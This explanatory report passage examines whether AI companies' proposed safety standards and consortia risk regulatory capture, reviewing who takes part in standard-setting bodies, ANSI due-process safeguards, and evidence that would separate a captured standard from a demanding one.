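Gomez has a commercial interest in the dispute, but Cohere could probably pay for a $5 million audit. Fortune (2026) reports that Cohere agreed to acquire Germany's Aleph Alpha, in a deal that would value the combined business at about $20 billion. A start-up with 20 employees could not pay for such an audit, and it is unlikely to be represented when the companies set the price.

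Other critics worry more that self-regulation will be too weak. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, and points out that he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf also objects to comparing embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, who have an effect only because the government can punish banks that ignore them.

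The companies deny trying to protect themselves. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the leading developers were working together to "prioritize safety". Amodei has asked for binding laws as well as voluntary rules, and the June proposal would let the government block a dangerous model while guarding against political favouritism. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, but he admitted to "a real tension" because staying ahead also speeds up the field.

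Some outsiders also doubt the accusation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out, though it concedes that large ones have often used existing rules to their advantage. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, thinks the executives are too competitive to form a lasting cartel. This is less reassuring about standards than about prices, because companies only have to agree once on a rule that suits them all.

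Amodei's threshold answers the simplest version of Gomez's charge well, since a company that only wanted to burden small rivals would not exempt them. It is less reassuring for a medium-sized developer about to cross the threshold, which may be the rival the leading companies most want to stop. It also does not meet Karpf's objection. A law with real penalties would, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's latest proposals got a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

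### What research shows about who takes part

Large companies are heavily represented in the groups that write rules for technology. *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025) reviews studies of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets many of the web's technical standards. The studies counted who edited the standards, joined working groups and wrote to the mailing lists. Large companies, especially American and European ones, predominated by each measure.

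AI seems to be similar. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studied the hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and found that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) reports that small companies, Indigenous communities and poorer countries are underrepresented in setting AI standards. It recommends paying for more of them to take part.

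Letting anyone help write a standard may not be enough to prevent capture. *Revisiting Sustainability by Design in AI Protocol Governance* (2026) compares two standards that let AI agents from different companies work together. An eight-seat committee has the final say over Google's Agent2Agent, while anybody can help develop a rival standard from the Ethereum community. Participation was highly unequal in both.

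These studies count who takes part, which is much easier than showing that a company changed a rule in its own favour. Large companies employ many of the experts, so they would hold many seats even on a committee that served the public well. A better study would compare early drafts with final standards and check whose objections led to changes and who gained from them.

Helping to write standards is also weak evidence that a company will behave well. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they made to the US government starting in 2023. At least 14 earned credit for working with other companies and standards bodies, but fewer than half earned credit for paying outsiders to report flaws in their AI systems. Overall scores ranged from 13.3% to 83.3%.

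### Four safeguards and how each can fail

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits organisations that write standards and sets rules for how they write them. Its due process rules allow anyone with a direct and material interest to state a position, have the committee consider it, and appeal if the result harms them (ANSI, 2023). An AI consortium could apply for accreditation or just copy the rules.

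| Safeguard | What it requires | How it can fail | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Balance of interests** | No single group dominates the committee | A consultant sits as a neutral expert but earns most of their income from one developer | Members declare their clients, shares and research grants |
| **Open participation** | Anybody the standard affects can take part | Only rich companies can spare the staff, or one side recruits voters | The consortium pays expenses and makes new members wait before voting |
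| **Answers to objections** | The committee considers each objection and replies in writing | It sends polite refusals and changes nothing | It publishes the objections, its replies and the votes |
| **Appeals** | Anybody the decision harms has a realistic way to challenge it | The appeal takes longer than the product stays on sale | Outsiders decide within 30 days |

ANSI (2025) requires an appeals process for procedural complaints, including complaints that the committee did not give a technical issue due process. Such an appeal can establish that the committee ignored an objection, but it may not help a developer whose objection the committee considered carefully and wrongly rejected.

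A balanced committee is better at stopping unfair rules than weak ones. Suppose AI developers hold four of 12 seats and a rule needs eight votes to be adopted. The developers would need four allies to pass a rule that hurt their competitors, but only one to block a strict rule, because five votes against leave seven in favour. The public could therefore get a standard that is fair to every company but requires very little of any of them. Deciding by simple majority would make both strict and unfair rules easier to pass.

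ANSI's own checks would be too slow for AI. ANSI typically audits an accredited organisation every five years (ANSI, *ASD Compliance Webinar 2025*, 2025). Between audits, the organisation returns a yearly form confirming that it follows the rules (ANSI, 2026). An AI consortium might replace its tests ten times in five years, so an outside reviewer should check its procedures at least once a year.

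### Telling a captured standard from a demanding one

A developer's opinion on whether a standard has been captured may depend on whether it passed the audit. Outsiders need better evidence than that, and much of it would come from the consortium's own results.

| What to check | Suggests capture | Suggests a demanding standard |
|---|---|---|
| **The authors' results** | All of them passed without changing anything | Some failed, or had to fix something first |
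| **Why newcomers failed** | Fees, paperwork or a tool they did not own | Faults that the auditor found in the data or model |
| **The wording of the rules** | They require methods that the authors already use | They name a harm and accept any method that prevents it |
| **Changes to the rules** | The consortium relaxed a rule after an author failed | Changes followed new evidence and applied only to later audits |
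| **Later incidents** | Companies that passed had as many as those that failed | Companies that passed had fewer |

None of these signs is conclusive. The companies that wrote the standard might all pass because they were already careful, and a company that looks harder for incidents will report more of them. But several signs pointing the same way would be hard to explain by chance.

The reasons for failure are probably the most useful, because they would be available within a year. Suppose seven of ten newcomers fail. If five of the seven gave up because they could not pay the fee, the standard is shutting companies out, whether or not anyone intended it to. If five failed because the auditor found opted-out conversations in their datasets, the standard is working as intended. The consortium could also waive the fee for the companies that failed and audit them again to see which ones the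 price had kept out.
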